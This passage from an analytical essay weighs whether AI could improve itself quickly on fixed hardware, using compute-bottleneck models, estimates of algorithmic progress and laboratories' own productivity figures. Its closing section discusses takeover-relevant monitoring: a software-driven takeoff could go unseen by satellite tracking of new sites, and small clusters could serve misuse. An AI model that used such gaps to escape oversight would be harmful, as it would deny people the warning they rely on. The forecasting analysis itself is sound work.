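An operator can also run fewer copies and have each one think for longer. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, assumes that using 10 to 100 times as much computing on a task has the same effect as using ten times as much to train the model. If each copy used 100 times as many tokens, the same hardware would run 540,000 workers instead of the 54 million in the table, but each would be more capable. This tradeoff works only over a few orders of magnitude, and no amount of extra thinking lets a weak model do every task.

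These chips are already in use. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the supply of tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold, so a developer that moved its chips to research would have to turn away customers. Better software, however, lets the same chips do more work. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Performance per dollar spent on chips grew by 49 percent a year, which leaves a factor of nearly nine to be explained by smaller models, better software and lower profit margins. If all of that came from needing less computing, a fixed stock of chips could do nearly nine times as much work each year as the year before, at the same quality.

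The main weakness in all these figures is that AI cannot yet do everything a researcher does. If it cannot judge which experiments are worth running, for example, five million copies of it could not replace a research laboratory.

### Three ways for AI to improve itself

Forethought describes three feedback loops through which AI could improve itself. In the software loop, AI develops better algorithms, training methods and data. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and the factories that make them.

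The software loop can work fastest. *GATE* treats a software improvement as raising the output of every existing chip, while a better chip design helps only chips made afterwards. A new chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build.

Forethought's estimate of about 12 orders of magnitude for software starts from 10²⁴ FLOP for a person's lifetime learning, or about 30 years of a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, it would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, which gives the first five orders of magnitude.

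The rest comes from learning more efficiently than people do. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them little, and evolution found the brain's design by blind search. Davidson and Houlden, in a 2025 report for Forethought, estimate that this could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. That brings the total to 9 to 15, with 12 in the middle.

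Each step of the estimate could be far off. It assumes that GPT-6 takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train, which would occupy a one-gigawatt site with GB200 systems for nine years. Ostrovsky estimated that a recent leading model took about 10²⁶ FLOP, and starting from that figure removes three orders of magnitude from the estimate. If the brain does 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the median of the estimates that AI Impacts collected, a lifetime of learning takes 10²⁷ FLOP rather than 10²⁴, which removes another three. The 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain are a judgement, unsupported by measurement. The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP also leaves out evolution's search, which took hundreds of millions of years to shape the brain that people are born with.

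Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve by six orders of magnitude, assuming that engineers approach the Landauer limit. Four of those six orders would require a different kind of computer, and the need for reliable bits would eliminate one or two of the four.

The estimate of five orders of magnitude for chip production is the product of two factors. Forethought assumed that AI used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity and that this share could rise 100-fold, to between 10 and 30 percent. It also assumed that solar power on Earth could increase energy capture about 3,000-fold. AI's capacity has since grown to a little under 1 percent of average electricity use, so its share can now rise only 11- to 33-fold before reaching 10 to 30 percent.

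The solar figure is more doubtful, because a 3,000-fold increase in electricity would need panels on the oceans as well as on all the land. Panels on all the world's land would produce about 1,800 times present electricity use, and panels on 1 percent of it would produce about 18 times. If panels covered 1 percent of the land and AI received 10 to 30 percent of the output, chips could use 200 to 600 times as much power as at the end of 2025.

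| Feedback loop | Forethought's room, in orders of magnitude | More cautious assumptions | Resulting room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | Training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, brain at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 6 |
| Chip technology | 6 | Conventional chips with the wires and voltages projected for 2037 | 1.5 |
| Chip production | 5 | Solar panels on 1 percent of land | 2.3 to 2.8 |
| All three | 23 | | About 10 |

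Even on cautious assumptions, software alone could raise effective compute a millionfold, though this is an upper limit that nobody may ever reach.

*GATE* also caps physical compute at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year. This is the estimated efficiency limit of conventional chips, about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, multiplied by 1 percent of the solar energy the Earth receives in a year. That 1 percent averages 1.6 million gigawatts, about 480 times the world's electricity use. The cap is meant to represent a limit on heat, since all the energy that chips use ends up warming their surroundings.

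At their full 8-bit speed, 15 million H100s would perform about 10³⁰ operations in a year. The ceiling is 200 million times higher, or about eight orders of magnitude. Forethought's figures for present-day chip technology and chip production add up to seven. If compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would take 21 years to reach the ceiling. *GATE* applies the ceiling gradually, with

**usable compute = Q / (1 + Q / ceiling)**

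where Q is the total computing capacity of the chips. When Q is a tenth of the ceiling, 91 percent of it is usable, and when Q equals the ceiling, half is. Better algorithms then multiply whatever is usable, so this is a limit on hardware and not on effective compute.

Even a distant limit on software improvement also slows progress. In *GATE*, the growth rate of software falls in proportion to the share of the available orders of magnitude that developers have already used. After a thousandfold gain, which is three orders of magnitude, the growth rate has fallen by a quarter if 12 were available at the start, or by half if six were.

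### Research labour and experiments

A developer needs computing power to find better algorithms as well as to use them. Researchers test an idea by training models with and without it, and some ideas that help small models do nothing for large ones. Many critics of a software-driven takeoff therefore expect that millions of AI systems doing research would soon be waiting for chips to run their experiments on.

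Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the dispute in two equations. The first describes how quickly algorithms improve:

**rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ**

A is the quality of the algorithms and F is research effort. The exponent φ shows how past progress affects the next discovery. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, while θ is a constant. The second equation combines research compute K and research labour L into effort:

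**F = (γ K^ρ + (1 − γ) L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ**

Here γ sets the weight of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If researchers' wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising developer will use about σ percent more compute per researcher. A high σ means labour and compute can easily replace each other. When σ is zero, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses.

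Suppose that a developer's research compute stays fixed while AI multiplies its research labour. With γ at 0.5 and starting effort set to 1, effort rises as follows:

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 | 330 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | No limit | No limit |

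Whenever σ is below 1, fixed compute limits effort, but the limit depends heavily on σ. Unlimited labour would only double effort at a σ of 0.5, but would raise it 16-fold at 0.8. A 16-fold increase could compress 16 years of software progress into one if researchers did not duplicate work and new ideas did not get harder to find.

Whitfill and Wu ask whether progress would keep accelerating, which is a stricter test. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers, so better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when φ + λ is greater than 1. If that sum is 1.2, each doubling of algorithm quality takes 13 percent less time than the one before, and in the equations infinitely many doublings happen in less than eight times the time the first one takes.

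If σ is below 1, effort eventually reaches its ceiling. After that, progress accelerates only if φ alone is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ that high implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then cause an explosion. With φ at 0.5 and effort at its ceiling, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the last. If the first took eight months, the fifth would take 32 months.

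A low σ therefore rules out endless acceleration, but not a large jump in speed when AI first takes over the research. That jump could matter as much for safety as what happens later.

### Two opposite estimates

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. This gave a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes.

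They then allowed for the growing size of AI models. An experiment that is informative for a small model may say little about a large one, so in the second version researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. The number of these is

**experiments = x × research compute / training compute**

where x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If they can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth the size of the largest run, x is 1,000. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra labour would be useless without more experiments.

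An invented example shows how the same data can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and developers respond by using 380 times as much per employee. σ is 2.58 when measured in raw compute. But if their largest training runs grow 1,000-fold over the same period, a full-size experiment becomes 100 times more expensive relative to wages. The number of full-size experiments per employee falls by only 62 percent, which gives a σ of about 0.2.

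The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company spent a third as much on it as on training in every year. Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs that year. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results. But if the ratio changed over the years, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate could be badly wrong, as they acknowledge. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research, and they had to guess many of the wages.

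### Ways around the bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu themselves give the main reply to the bottleneck argument, which is that more labour can improve the choice and design of experiments, so researchers learn more from the same chips. In their second equation, this means raising x. If AI researchers could learn from experiments a ten-thousandth the size of the largest run, instead of a thousandth, they could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same hardware. The second estimate of σ does not rule this out, because it treats x as fixed. For the wider debate, Whitfill and Wu cite a post by Tom Davidson.

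A developer could also use more chips for research even if the world's stock stayed fixed. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. About half of its compute that year went to research and training, and the rest served users. Moving all of it to research would double OpenAI's research compute, and using the whole world's stock would increase it about 17-fold.

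The leading developers use only a minority of existing chips. If they could outbid the current users of the rest, they could rent more chips without anyone building a power station. This would give them a large one-time boost in computing power.

Human labor, as well as chips, could limit a takeoff. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents an economic model in which some research tasks still need people. Better AI both lets each chip do more research and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If people must still do 10 percent of the tasks and AI does the rest instantly, research can go at most ten times as fast, as in Amdahl's law. The model deliberately leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training, so it cannot show whether a takeoff is possible on fixed hardware.

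Improvement can also stall because AI is better at some kinds of research than others. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the result a "growth spurt". Suppose training consists of two steps that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI eliminates all the computing in that step, training becomes only twice as efficient. Some methods also have low limits. Software that already uses 50 percent of a chip's rated speed can at most double its output.

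### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute developers need to reach a given level of performance. *GATE* cites studies in which this compute halves every 9 to 16 months, a gain of 1.7- to 2.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

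Other estimates range widely. A 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI found gains of about threefold a year in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A 2025 study that included later stages of training estimated gains of 3.5-fold, and Ho's estimate for all stages in 2026 was tenfold. Developers now publish so little about their training runs that figures for models since 2024 are especially uncertain.

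Much of this progress may depend on having more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some new methods save a lot of compute only when developers train very large models.

Whether better algorithms could drive a takeoff on fixed hardware depends partly on how they combine with compute. In the usual formula, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000, and making the algorithms ten times better raises it to 100,000. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) × T. Capability again starts at 10,000, but better algorithms add nothing until compute grows too.

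The true relationship probably lies somewhere between the two. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual formula is wrong, but suggest a reason why past data may make the problem look worse than it is. Developers expected to have much more compute each year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that would do best on a fixed amount. If a shortage of power or money stopped hardware growth, they would have a strong reason to look for such algorithms, though no one knows how many exist.

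### Whether AI research already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. This is close to what the objection's fifth claim says cannot happen. They test for it by following one round of improvement:

- AI capability rises by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.
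- The better AI raises research productivity by some percentage, r.
- Algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by about the same percentage, because in the past both research effort and efficiency grew roughly threefold a year.
- Each 1 percent rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, judging by how scores have risen with training compute.

One point of improvement therefore produces 6.5 × r further points, with r written as a decimal. The process sustains itself if 6.5 × r exceeds 1, which requires r to be above about 15 percent.

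They estimate r by comparing two of Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers more productive. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point (ln 4 / 16). Each point then leads to about 0.56 more, and the successive gains add up to 2.3 points, including the first.

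Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, but that the feedback is getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But an average over 16 points doesn't show recent changes. If the whole gain had come with the last nine points, the current rate would already be at the threshold.

The threshold also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. The next table shows their calculation repeated with other published estimates of that rate, with research effort still growing threefold a year.

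| Algorithmic progress per year | Productivity gain per point needed for self-sustaining progress |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small scale) | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest scale) | 18% |
| 3-fold (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages, 2025 estimate) | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages, 2026 estimate) | 7% |

The estimated gain of 9 percent would be enough at the highest rate, but less than a quarter of what is needed at the lowest. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold a year recently, which would raise every threshold in the table. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that feedback is still too weak, but this conclusion depends heavily on the rates assumed.

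### The laboratories' own measures

Developers report that AI has large effects on their own research. By Anthropic's count, each of its engineers added about eight times as many lines of code to its software per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Even if research productivity had risen by the same factor, the gain would be 13 percent per point, just below the 15 percent threshold. It has probably risen less, since code is only one part of research and more lines do not always mean more progress. In a survey by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which is only 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points.

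Anthropic also compared its models' decisions with those of human researchers during AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. This comparison is more relevant than counting code, because AI could get around a shortage of chips by choosing good experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth reflects how much OpenAI values the work, but doesn't measure how much the work speeds up discovery.

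In tests that developers publish with their models, the models generally do better on well-defined optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they solve few of the most complex debugging problems. Apart from METR's survey, these measures come from companies with an interest in appearing to lead. Cunningham and colleagues ask these companies to publish how they divide spending between researchers, experiments and running AI for research, which would help to show whether compute is the bottleneck.

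In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 8 percent, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system could still need more chips to keep improving.

### What a limit on power would change

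A limit on power would slow AI progress. Training compute for leading models grows about fivefold a year and algorithms improve about threefold, so effective compute, the product of the two, grows about 15-fold. If power stayed at its present level and compute grew only through better chips, it would grow 1.4-fold a year, and effective compute would grow about fourfold. Measured in orders of magnitude, this is roughly half the present pace. Progress would be slower still if better algorithms need ever-larger training runs, but faster if AI speeds up software research.

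If new sites became hard to power, those who already had sites would keep their lead, and fewer companies could compete to build the most capable models. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. A small group is easier to regulate, but a takeoff within it would give one company or government a large advantage over everyone else.

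Limited electricity would restrict who can train leading models much more than who can use them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models whose weights anyone can download have been about four months behind the best closed ones. As long as developers keep releasing such models, a group that could never train one can still run it.

Epoch AI and the International Energy Agency already track the construction of large sites by satellite, so a takeoff that needed new gigawatt sites would give about two years' warning. A software-driven takeoff would run in existing buildings, and satellite images would not reveal it.

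Misuse of AI is harder to detect from outside than training, because it needs far less hardware. Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI is that each H100-equivalent does the work of about 15 people on tasks within AI's abilities. At that rate, a thousand H100s could do the work of 15,000 people while drawing about 1.7 megawatts, including overheads, less than a five-hundredth of the power of a gigawatt site. If models could already do the work, a group could use these chips to break into computer systems or spread propaganda without any further improvement in AI. The same applies to help with engineered pathogens, one of the dangers that Hartmann left outside his argument. That help may take only a few copies of a sufficiently capable model, which someone could run despite a power shortage.
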